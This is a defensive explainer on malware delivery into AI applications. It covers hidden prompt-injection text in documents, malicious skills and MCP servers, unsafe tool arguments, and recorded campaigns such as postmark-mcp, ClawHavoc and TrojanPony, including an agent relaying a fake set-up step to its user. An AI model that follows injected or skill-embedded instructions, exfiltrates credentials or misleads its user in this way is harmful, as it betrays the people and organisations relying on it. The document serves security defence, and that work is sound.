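# Securing AI applications against malware delivered through files, tool calls and generated code

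## How malware enters and runs in an AI application

Malware is software written to harm the person or organisation that runs it. It may steal passwords, encrypt files and demand a ransom, or give an outsider control of the machine. Attackers have long sent it as email attachments, disguised it as useful programs and hidden it in the shared code libraries that developers download. AI applications give them more ways to deliver it. An AI application is software built around a language model, together with the files, tools and data connected to it. Many now open documents from strangers, load models and add-ons published by third parties, send requests to outside services and run code that a model has just written. Some are agents, meaning the model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, over several steps. Criminals already use these routes. Researchers at the security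 firm Acronis found more than 575 malicious add-ons for the agent OpenClaw, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026).

Suppose a home insurer runs an AI assistant for its claims department. A customer uploads photographs of storm damage to their roof and a roofer's invoice. The assistant extracts the text, looks up the policy, and confirms the storm with an outside weather service. It uses a second model, which the insurer downloaded from a public repository, to estimate the damage from the photographs. It writes a short Python program to total the costs, then emails the customer a proposed settlement. Throughout, it follows a downloaded folder of instructions for reading repair estimates. All this happens on the insurer's server, under an account that can read the policy database and send email.

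### Delivery and execution

Malware does harm only after a malicious object arrives (delivery) and something runs it (execution). The payload, the part of the attack that does the damage, may be separate from the object that arrives first. For example, an invoice can contain a single line of text that leads a program to download the payload later.

A ransomware program sitting unopened in the insurer's upload folder has been delivered but has not run. It is still dangerous, because if a claims handler downloads the attachment and double-clicks it, it runs on the handler's laptop. In that case, the assistant has passed on the malware without running anything malicious itself.

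A language model reads a file without running it. It takes in text, or an image converted to numbers, and computes a continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If a roofer's invoice contained the complete source code of a virus, the model would process that code much as it processes the roofer's address.

The model can affect things beyond its own output only through a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. When the assistant needs the customer's policy, the model outputs the name of the lookup tool and a policy number. Ordinary code in the application reads that request, queries the database and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues, perhaps with another request, until it produces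 a final answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise describes the application executing the code after it receives the model's call.

Conventional software always sits between a model's output and any real action, and a developer can program that software to block the action. For most tools this software is the application's own code, but for a few, including web search and one form of code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers.

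### Uploaded and retrieved files

Before the model can read a file, such as a roofer's invoice, another program has to open it. A PDF reader extracts the text, an image decoder turns a compressed photograph into pixels, and an unpacking program opens a zip archive. These programs process bytes that an attacker may have chosen, and a bug in one of them can let a malformed file run code on the server before the model receives any text. Some files, such as office documents with macros, carry code by design, and that code runs if the program that opens the file permits it.

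Files can also reach an AI application without being uploaded. If the assistant searches the web or a shared drive, anyone who can write to a page or folder there can get material into the same programs that process uploads. Agents that write software face a related risk because a project folder normally contains files that automate set-up and testing. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) warn developers in *Beyond source code* that merely opening such a project, or starting its debugger, may run an attacker's commands.

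The words in a file can also lead to malware running, once a model with tools reads them. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. Suppose the invoice includes, in white letters on a white background, a line telling the assistant to download a "valuation program" from a web address and start it. The PDF reader extracts white text like any other text, and the application places it in the model's input alongside the insurer's own instructions. The model may then output a tool call that downloads and starts the program. If it does, the application carries out the call like any other, and malware runs on the server even though the PDF was harmless to every program that opened it. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries describe the same sequence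 with email, in which a phishing message causes an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in documents, mark the documents as data, or scan for suspicious phrases, and these measures may well make attacks fail more often. But the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* classes them all as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions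 and data on a technology that lacks one. It recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with its own authority that an outsider can manipulate into using that authority on their behalf.

### Third-party models and skills

The insurer also brings in components on purpose, including its damage-estimation model, which is essentially a large file of numbers that a program loads into memory. With some file formats, loading only reads the numbers. Others use pickle, a Python storage format whose contents can run code when loaded, so a malicious payload can run before the model processes a photograph. The model may still produce accurate estimates afterwards.

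A skill is a downloadable folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Anthropic announced skills in October 2025, and many other agents have since adopted them (Cano Gabarda, 2026, *Agent Skills*). Anthropic's documentation describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. At start-up, the model receives only the skill's name and a short description. When a request matches the description, the agent reads the main instruction file. It opens further files or runs the bundled scripts only if the instructions call for them. When the agent runs a script, the model receives the output but not the code, so even a model that is good at spotting malicious code has no chance to spot it unless the agent also opens the script.

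An attacker who publishes a skill can use its description to make it look benign and place the attack in the main instructions, the bundled scripts, or the reference files that the instructions point to (*From Instructions to Exploits*, 2026). In an example from *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a skill offers help with a numerical library, but its instructions include a "health check" that copies the developer's private key to an outside server. The rest of the skill is legitimate, and an agent that auto-approves minor actions runs the check without anyone looking at it.

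Malicious text in a skill resembles prompt injection but is in one respect worse. A model that could perfectly separate data from instructions would ignore orders in the roofer's invoice but follow those in a skill, because the insurer installed the skill to instruct it. Anthropic advises users to treat adding a skill like installing software, which means deciding beforehand whether to trust the publisher and reading everything in the folder.

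### Tool calls

The weather service connects to the assistant through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data through this protocol. The application contains a matching client, which requests the server's list of tools and passes their names, descriptions and schemas to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the call to the server, the server carries it out, and the client adds the reply to the model's input. One application can connect to many servers from different publishers. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", so the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

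A tool may itself be malicious. If an insurer installs a weather server on its own machine, the server is a program that can report the weather accurately while copying files in the background. If the publisher hosts the server elsewhere, it cannot access the insurer's files directly, but its description still goes into the model's input and can contain instructions. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers in which a malicious server's tool descriptions led an AI application to expose WhatsApp messages that the application could reach through a separate, trusted connection. The server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use. The model can do little to detect a malicious tool because it receives the tool's description and results but never its code.

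A legitimate tool can also return malicious content. A search tool that retrieves a web page returns whatever an attacker wrote there, including instructions or a link to a harmful file. Yang and colleagues describe a server's reply as "data to the protocol but instructions to the LLM". Vetting the tool's publisher therefore gives little protection against this attack. The specification requires servers to clean their outputs and advises applications to check results before passing them to the model, but it gives neither a method for telling malicious text from harmless text.

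A tool built without malicious intent may also handle the model's arguments unsafely. For example, a converter might take a file name and build an operating system command from it. If the name contains characters that the system interprets as the start of a second command, the system runs that command too, so an attacker only needs to influence the file name. The NSA reports that unsanitised arguments in open-source MCP agents let malicious actors run arbitrary commands through legitimate interfaces. The known fix for this old kind of programming error is to check each argument and pass it as a value that cannot become part of a command. The MCP specification requires servers to validate their inputs, but the protocol cannot force developers to comply. A schema alone may not help much either, because a malicious file name still satisfies a schema that only requires a string.

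### Generated code

The assistant writes a Python program to total the roofer's costs, and the application runs it. Harmful code can be created this way inside the application, after all checks on incoming files have finished.

Code that the model writes can cause harm in a few ways. Hidden text in the invoice may steer the model into adding a step that sends data elsewhere. Even without being steered, the model may write careless code that pastes the roofer's company name into a system command. This is the same flaw as in the converter, but in a program that no one will review. Or the code may install a software package from a public registry under a name the model got wrong and an attacker has since claimed. The six agencies list tools and agents that load new packages while running as a source of exposure to untrusted code.

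What a malicious program can do depends heavily on where it runs. According to late-2025 documentation from Anthropic, a skill's script that runs through the company's API has no internet access and cannot install packages. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the same script has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. A payload that depends on sending stolen files to an outside address would fail through the API but could succeed in Claude Code.

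### Permissions

If the model follows the hidden line in the invoice, the damage depends on what the assistant can do, even if the text is nearly the same each time. If the assistant can only read the current claim and write a summary for a human, the result is a bad summary. If it can also send email, the attacker may get the customer's file or send other customers a message from a genuine company address. If it can also run programs on a server with access to the policy database, it can expose the data of every customer the insurer has.

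The agencies hold that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it brings. "The agent already has the permissions it needs," a researcher at the security firm Ox Security said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. An attacker who controls the agent's instructions doesn't need to break into the database, because the agent has a working login. The agencies' guidance includes a hypothetical case in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed each step.

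Tools can also have more access than people realise. A script or tool started by the assistant usually gets all the permissions of the account it runs under, unless someone has restricted it. The weather server needs only a date and a postcode, but if it is installed locally with default settings, it may also be able to read the policy database's password.

### Control points

A control point is a place in the application where the insurer can check, change or stop an object or action. There are six, ordered by when an attack is likely to reach them.

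| Control point | What happens there in the claims assistant | What the insurer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | An upload or a retrieved page reaches the server | Scan it, refuse its file type, or convert it to a simpler one |
| Loading | A program opens the invoice, a photograph or a model file | Use a loader that reads only data, and keep it away from other systems |
| Installation | Staff, or the agent itself, add a skill, package or MCP server | Allow only approved publishers and versions |
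| Tool call | The model has output a request and the application has not yet run it | Check the arguments, ask a person, or refuse |
| Execution | A tool, script or generated program starts | Limit the files, accounts and computing time it can use |
| Outgoing network traffic | A running program contacts an outside address | Block every address not on a list |

Few attacks pass through all six. Code that the model wrote skips entry and installation. A malicious MCP server on the insurer's machine starts running when the application launches it, so a check on tool calls comes too late to stop it. Outgoing traffic comes last because many attacks need the network twice, to fetch the payload and to send out what it steals. The NSA recommends a filter that permits only named addresses. However, the assistant is allowed to send email, and a filter on web addresses would not detect a customer file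 sent as an attachment.

The controls fall into four groups. Inspection examines an object to decide whether to admit it, using known signatures, rules, a model's judgement or detonation, which means running the object on an isolated machine to see what it does. Format restriction admits only file types that leave little or no room for code. Verification of origin relies on provenance, which is verifiable information about who made an object and whether it has changed since. Containment limits what code can reach while it runs, typically inside a sandbox, a restricted environment for the application's own code and tools. Only containment can work when an object has been misjudged beforehand, provided someone has set the limits tightly enough.

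## What inspection can decide in theory

No scanner can judge every invoice, skill and generated program correctly. If one could, the insurer would have little need for format restrictions, checks of origin or sandboxes. Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) proves in a few steps that no scanner can detect every virus without error, and related results cover almost every kind of harmful behaviour. These proofs rule out less than they first seem to. Inspection also has two limits that the proofs do not cover. A scanner may read a file differently from the program that later opens it, and the same action may be legitimate in one task and theft in another.

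### Cohen's argument

Cohen called a program a virus if it can infect others, meaning that it changes them so that they contain a copy of it, which may differ from the original. Suppose a perfect detector exists. It accepts the text of any program, always finishes, and correctly returns either "virus" or "not a virus".

An attacker can then write a program that contains the detector as a subroutine and runs it on the program's own text. If the detector returns "virus", the program stops without infecting anything. If it returns "not a virus", the program infects another program.

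If the detector returns "virus", the program never infects anything, and if it returns "not a virus", the program goes on to infect. The detector is wrong in both cases, and it must return one or the other, so no detector can always be right.

The argument doesn't depend on infection. With "encrypts the claims database" in place of "infects another program", the same steps rule out a perfect ransomware detector. Keeping the detector secret doesn't make it perfect, because there is still a program that it misjudges, and secrecy only makes that program harder to find. Randomness doesn't help either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that if a detector that flips coins were right at least two-thirds of the time on every program, someone could turn it into one that is always right, which is impossible.

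### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice had already proved a more general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. The theorem applies to what a program does, not to its text, so a scanner can easily check whether the text contains the word "delete", but no scanner can decide correctly, for every program, whether it will ever delete a customer's record.

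Strictly, the theorem covers the output a program computes from each input. Pérez-Acle proves a counterpart for visible actions a program takes while running, such as performing a forbidden operation.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. For any calculation, someone could build a program that carries it out without sending any data, then copies the policy database to an outside server. This program steals data if and only if the calculation finishes. A perfect detector of data theft could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible. Unlike Cohen's program, this one does not need to contain a copy of the detector.

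Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. It is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote. The program passed all the tests, which ran it for up to a million steps.

The example also shows that detonation can prove a program harmful, if the program performs the forbidden action during the trial run. A run without that action does not prove the program safe. Cohen described a virus that does no damage until a chosen date, so a trial run before that date would not reveal the damage.

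Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply Rice's theorem to agents that run programs. They show that no checkpoint between the model and the computer can block every program that behaves the same way as a given dangerous program while letting all others through. A fixed list of forbidden programs does worse, because infinitely many programs behave like the dangerous one and the list will always miss some.

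### What the proofs leave open

The proofs concern a detector that accepts every program, always gives an answer and never errs. Dropping any one of these requirements removes the contradiction. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) likewise concludes that defenders have to redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

A detector may return "unknown". The Linux kernel takes this approach with eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the kernel. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider call this kind of rule a conservative approximation in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*. For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, but a checker can admit only programs that stop within 100 steps. It would then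 also reject slower programs that do eventually stop.

A safe rule can reject many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle tested the simplest safe rule on every possible toy machine of a given size. The rule admits a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. It never admitted a harmful machine. It admitted 71.9% of the harmless machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

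Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it. His own sample virus began with the line "1234567", so a check for that line would stop it until the attacker changed the line. He suggested that defenders might accept many false alarms and some misses to catch a large number of viruses. The proofs show that every detector makes at least one error, but not how often errors occur on the files that people actually receive.

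Pérez-Acle's simulations give some sense of the difference. Among 2.2 million randomly generated small programs, 1.6% performed the forbidden operation. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the harmful ones among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions. A 128-step test missed none at any length. He then followed Cohen's argument and wrote programs to defeat particular detectors. Each of seven fast detectors failed on the program written against it, at every time limit he tried. Only the detector that ran the program for the whole time limit was right.

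Random toy programs are a poor guide to the error rates of real scanners, which only benchmarks can measure. But malware authors can test their work against the scanners that defenders use, so a scanner's results on ordinary files may well overstate its performance against their malware.

Finally, a detector can be perfect on a restricted class of objects. *Formalization of malware through process calculi* (2009) looks for classes of programs in which detecting self-replication remains decidable. Every real program seems at first to belong to such a class, because real computers have finite memory and applications can impose time limits. With a time limit, a defender can find out whether a program misbehaves by running it until the limit.

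Even when programs have a time limit, Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must, on some programs, run for nearly as long as the limit allows. In the worst case, a perfect check beforehand is no faster than running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden operation if it comes. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result for agents with limited context and running time. Deciding whether such an agent will run a dangerous program is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, and having the agent's full description does not make the worst case easier.

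### When the scanner and the reader disagree

Even if the insurer's scanner correctly judges everything it extracts from a file, it may still admit malware, because the program that opens the file next may extract something else. A file is a string of bytes whose meaning depends on the program that parses them into text, images or instructions. As Cohen put it, "information only has meaning in its interpretation".

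Researchers in language-theoretic security, or LangSec, study this problem by treating each input format as a formal language with a grammar, a set of rules for which inputs are valid and how they divide into parts. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) formalised the "parse tree differential" attack, which exploits differences in how two programs divide up the same input. According to *CBCL* (2026), Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman demonstrated such attacks on X.509, the certificate standard that websites use to prove their identity. The authority that signs a certificate and the browser that relies on it may read its contents differently. Android once had a similar flaw, in which the program that verified an app's signature and the program that installed the app read different contents from the same package, so a valid signature did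 not guarantee that the installed code was what the publisher had signed.

An algorithm can decide whether two grammars accept exactly the same inputs if both are regular or deterministic context-free. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack* explains that no such algorithm exists for richer grammars, and recommends avoiding them wherever security depends on two parsers agreeing. Even for the simpler grammars, the result applies to the parsers only if each one implements its grammar correctly.

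Office documents are complex, and their specification runs to more than 5,000 pages. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) compared what a person sees on screen with the output of ten widely used programs that extract text from these documents for language models. It found 19 places in the format where at least one program extracted content that a person cannot see, and 12 where at least one omitted content that a person can see.

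In one of Li's examples, a spreadsheet stores a total of 1,000,000, but its number format makes Excel display the value in thousands, so a person sees $1,000. An extractor that ignores the format passes 1,000,000 to the model. The file is valid and contains neither malicious code nor instructions to the model, so malware scanners have nothing to detect. Li tested five attacks based on such differences against eight chat assistants and coding agents, and at least one attack worked on each system. These attacks deliver false information and do not run malware, but code can also be hidden in files, including model files, when the checker and the reader interpret them differently.

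Li's defence, Prism, uses the format's own rules to rebuild the text a person would see, and gives the model only that text. The insurer could apply the principle more widely by having one program parse each upload and pass on only its own clean result. Later programs would then never read the original bytes, so an attacker would have no second reading to exploit.

### When the task decides

Some objects remain ambiguous even if everyone agrees on their contents. A program that copies every file in a folder to an outside server may be a backup tool or data-stealing malware. The "health check" described earlier, which sends a developer's private key elsewhere, is theft in a skill for a numerical library, but a skill for moving a developer's account to a new computer might send the key at the developer's request.

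Cohen pointed out that detecting viruses by their behaviour requires the defender to define which behaviour is legitimate, because viruses use the same system services as other programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus, because it modifies another program to include an evolved copy of itself. Franco and Gershenson add that people may disagree about what counts as harm, since Alice may consider a program safe if it damages only Bob. They avoid this disagreement in their proofs by starting from a program that everyone already agrees is dangerous.

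Software can enforce some rules on an agent's tool calls without judging the purpose of each call. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that can send email and transfer money. A cap on the total sent to each recipient per day needs only a running count, so software can enforce it exactly. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce. Software can easily check the recipient against a list, but deciding whether the message contains personal information takes a judge, usually another model, that will sometimes be wrong.

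Ray shows that the available information limits how accurate such a judge can be. For any given rate of misses, there is a lowest achievable rate of false alarms, and no rule or combination of rules using the same information can go below it. More information can lower that minimum, but doesn't always.

Suppose the claims assistant emails a customer's file to an outside address. This is routine if the address belongs to a loss adjuster the insurer hired, and a data breach if it belongs to an attacker. A check that receives only the message may be unable to distinguish the two cases. One that also receives the claim record and the list of hired adjusters is much more likely to do so. But the extra information must come from a source the attacker cannot write to. Ray finds that error rates calibrated on ordinary cases do not carry over to cases where an attacker can alter what the judge reads.

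Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons a control may fail. It may be unable to observe what matters, or it may lack the computing power to work out the answer from what it observes. Cohen's proof is about computing power. A scanner that never received the task fails because it cannot observe what matters, and a more capable scanner with the same inputs would also fail.

### Alternatives to judging arbitrary objects

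A defender who cannot reliably judge arbitrary objects can depend on such judgements less often. Cohen traced the spread of viruses to three conditions: people share information, recipients can pass it on, and the receiving computer can interpret it as a program of any kind. He considered complete isolation the only provably safe policy, but unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work. The other three groups of controls restrict the same conditions less severely.

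**Admitting only formats that cannot carry code** removes general interpretation, the ability to run data as a program. Cohen gives the example of a system that can only display files, and so cannot be infected by a virus. Similarly, if a model file holds only numbers, a scanner doesn't have to decide whether it contains malicious code. It only has to check that the file follows the format, which is decidable for a simple format. This protection assumes that the program reading the file has no exploitable bugs. It also does not stop prompt injection, which can arrive in plain text.

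**Admitting only known objects** limits sharing. The insurer keeps a list of approved skills, packages and model files, each with a fingerprint (a short value computed from the file's contents), and refuses everything else. Comparing a fingerprint with a finite list always gives an answer. Someone still has to decide what goes on the list, but they can do it once and more carefully than a scanner can check each upload. Cohen described a version in which a user accepts information only if two particular people have both handled it.

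A list of approved files and programs cannot include a customer's new invoice or a program that the model has just written. It also protects much less once it contains an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. Franco and Gershenson prove that deciding whether a program is dangerous is then as hard as it was without the list, because an agent can call only approved tools and still pass one of them a dangerous program as input.

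**Limiting what a running object can do** doesn't require the insurer to predict anything. Hamlen and colleagues use the example of a rule that no program may write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that starts the computer. No check done beforehand can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever write there, but a monitor can enforce the rule on every program by blocking the write when the program attempts it.

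This works for rules that an identifiable event would break. Ray's counterexample is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When a program requests a payment, the monitor cannot determine whether the confirmation will arrive, and if it allows the payment, it cannot take the money back. A monitor may also intervene after a program has done part of its work, leaving someone to undo that part.

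## Recorded attacks

Security firms have documented several campaigns in which criminals used AI applications to deliver or run malware. In most of them, the victim or the victim's agent installed the malicious component, believing it was a useful tool. The home insurer's closest equivalents to these components are the weather service's MCP server and the downloaded instructions for reading repair estimates. The attackers mostly wanted credentials (passwords, keys and login tokens) that give access to other systems.

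The firm that discovers a campaign usually has the malicious files, so its report tends to be reliable on how the attack worked but much less reliable on how many people it harmed.

### An update to an email tool

Postmark, an email delivery service, publishes an MCP server on GitHub that lets AI assistants send email through Postmark. A developer in Paris copied the code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The copy worked as promised through version 1.0.15, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the developer a blind copy of every outgoing email. Koi, the security firm that reported the package in September 2025, described it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

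Whenever an assistant sent an invoice or a password reset, the server's developer received a copy. The server added the hidden recipient after receiving the model's tool call and then returned the usual confirmation, so neither the model nor a check on the call's arguments could have detected the theft. A filter on outgoing traffic would probably have missed it too, because the copy left through Postmark like the genuine email.

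A list of approved versions would have helped more, because an insurer that had approved 1.0.15 would have stayed on it until someone reviewed the update. The reviewer would still have had to spot the added line, which is easy when comparing the two versions and much harder when reading the whole package.

Koi's scanner flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed. The developer did not answer Koi's questions, but he deleted the package from npm. This stopped new downloads, but copies already installed could go on sending him their users' email.

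npm recorded about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi guessed that 20% of these were in active use, treated that as 300 organisations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. It arrived at 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Only the download figure is a measurement, and even that can include automated systems that fetch the same package again and again.

### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Users often connect it to their email, calendar and messaging accounts, and extend it with skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Attackers published 28 malicious skills on ClawHub between 27 and 29 January 2026, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026). Hundreds more followed between 31 January and 2 February.

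The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools, YouTube downloaders, stock trackers and updaters. Many had long, professional-looking documentation with a prominent warning that the user must first install a helper program, which was the malware. Windows users had to download a file from GitHub and run it, and Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal.

The Windows malware was a trojan that could record keystrokes. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) identified the Mac malware as Atomic Stealer, which its makers rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys used to log in to other computers. OpenSourceMalware judged a different Mac file from the same campaign to be a new strain of another program, NovaStealer.

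Most of these skills did nothing until someone followed the instructions. At first, attackers persuaded the user directly. The security firm Trend Micro later described a version in which the agent reads the fake requirement and presents it to its user as a genuine set-up step. A dialogue box then asks for the user's password. Many defences rely on a person approving risky steps, but here the request comes from an assistant that person already trusts.

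Separating the malware from the skill that delivered it also affected what scanners found. VirusTotal, a Google service, checks submitted files with many antivirus products. None of them flagged a skill named "Yahoo Finance", which contained almost no code. But several flagged the Windows program that its instructions told users to download, and 16 flagged the final Mac program. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) concludes that "the malware is the workflow". It also promotes VirusTotal's own remedy, a tool that uses a language model to summarise what a skill's instructions would do.

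A few skills attacked without a fake prerequisite, so users could not have avoided them by being wary of set-up steps. Two tools for searching a prediction market returned search results, but each search also opened a connection that gave the attacker control of the computer. A weather skill read the agent's configuration file, which holds its secret keys, and sent the contents to an outside address.

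Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub differ. Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and found 341 malicious, 335 of which it attributed to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. OpenSourceMalware counted 386, 354 of them from a single account. VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from that account and found all of them malicious. These counts overlap, so adding them would count some skills more than once. By 16 February Koi had raised its total to 824, while the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

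ClawHub responded slowly. OpenSourceMalware wrote repeatedly to ClawHub's administrators and to OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, by email and on social media. Most of the skills were still available in the project's public GitHub repository when OpenSourceMalware last updated its account, on 3 February. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake version of ClawHub's command-line tool. ClawHub removed the fake on 3 February, but a near-identical skill with a slightly different name stayed up and had nearly 100 installations. ClawHub later began scanning the skills it lists.

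### Skills that changed after listing

In July 2026 an attacker cloned Paperclip, a popular AI tool, along with the useful skills that come with it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the sequence of events from archived web pages and the clone's change history.

- **2 July:** The attacker registered a look-alike web domain, created a GitHub organisation whose name added "get" to the real one, and copied Paperclip's entire source code.
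- **5 July:** The cloned skills appeared on skills.sh, a public directory run by the cloud company Vercel. They were exact copies of the legitimate ones.
- **6 July:** The attacker added malicious code to the surrounding project, but left the skills' own files clean.
- **11 July:** The attacker added malicious set-up instructions to the skills. The leading skill reached eighth place on the directory's trending list that day.
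- **30 July:** The attacker added a further trigger, which ran the malware automatically when someone installed the cloned software.
- **2 August:** Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

A scanner that passed these skills on 5 July would have been right, but its verdict would have been out of date six days later. To stay useful, a verdict has to apply to one exact version of the files, and the directory has to withdraw it when anything changes. The directory would also have had to check outside the skill's own folder, where the first malicious code was added.

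The attacker also exploited the way agents load skills in stages. The main files described ordinary tasks. The malicious command was in a separate set-up guide, which the agent opened only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several harmless-looking skills referred the agent to the one containing the guide. In the text, the attacker presented their own copy as the "only supported" way to install the program and warned agents against using the genuine package.

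The command fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it. On a Mac or Linux computer, the script checked 127 locations for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and the settings of AI coding tools, then sent off whatever it found. Zenity ran the skills on isolated machines and saw the script arrive and collect credentials. Detonation worked well here because the attacker's server was responding and the test made the agent open the guide.

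The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Other researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, whereas the skills stayed up for three weeks after the attacker altered them. Zenity takes this as a sign that defenders watch skill directories less closely than package registries. That is plausible, but the packages may also have been easier to detect because they contained the credential-stealing program itself, while the skills contained only written instructions for fetching it. Both packages continued to record downloads until 26 July, 13 days after researchers identified the first.

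Removing the listings did not clean computers that had already installed the skills, as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on 7 August. Zenity also found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, and hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, possibly for later attacks.

### TrojanPony

Ponytail is a skill that encourages a coding agent to write as little code as possible. In late July 2026, a GitHub account published supposedly improved versions of Ponytail and other popular skills. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that the copies kept the original features and added a hidden Windows program. The security firm AIR Security named the campaign TrojanPony and described it publicly on 26 November.

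One fake ran the hidden program during installation, and another ran it each time someone used the skill. A plugin version started it with administrator rights in an invisible window. In each case the program was a genuine updater from the text editor Notepad++, renamed but still carrying a valid digital signature. When it ran, it loaded a library (a file of code that other programs use) from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious one. The signature proved who had made the updater but nothing about the library, so anyone who relies on signatures has to check every file that will run.

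The library installed MopsStealer, a trojan that downloads further components, including one that steals credentials. It set up four scheduled tasks so that it would start again after a reboot.

AIR found the malicious files in 487 public repositories, of which 413 were forks, or copies made by other accounts. According to IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), 51 of the rest were linked to a fake PC version of Grand Theft Auto VI, 20 belonged to real developers, and three were fake AI desktop applications. The attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to alter the developers' repositories. The original account has since disappeared, but its forks were still online when AIR counted them.

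Five of the fake skills reached GitHub's trending pages with a combined 2,482 stars, which users give to show approval of a project. AIR thinks the attacker probably bought the stars.

skills.sh listed one of the fake ponytail copies with passes from three separate scanners, made by Gen, Socket and Snyk. The listing was still there on 29 November, three days after AIR's report, according to Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026). Three passes give less reassurance than they appear to if the scanners look for similar things. In this instance a cruder rule could have worked better. A skill that only advises an agent on coding style has no need for a Windows program, so a directory that refused unexplained executable files would have turned it away without judging what the program did.

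### Project folders and coding tools

Two recorded attacks went through the tools that software developers use to write code. Developers are attractive targets because their computers often hold credentials for their employers' systems.

Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe an attack in which commands were hidden in a set-up file in a project folder. The folder was labelled as a coding challenge, and someone submitted the file to VirusTotal on 19 March 2026. When the user opens the folder, an editor reads the file, and the commands in it download code from the internet and run it. Antivirus products did not flag the file for several days. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, confirmed that it was malicious.

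The downloaded material closely resembled that used in campaigns that send IT professionals fake technical tests. Researchers often attribute these campaigns to North Korean groups. Google gives no number of victims, and it is unclear from the sample whether anybody opened the folder.

Google's other examples vary in how clearly they were malicious. One skill file directed the agent to send its API keys, the secret codes that give access to paid services, to an outside address as "maintenance" without telling the user. Nobody had flagged it in nearly two months. Two settings files redirected Claude Code's traffic from Anthropic to unrelated companies, which could then read every prompt and any source code that passed through. Google calls these files suspicious, but someone might have installed one knowingly to get cheaper access to the model.

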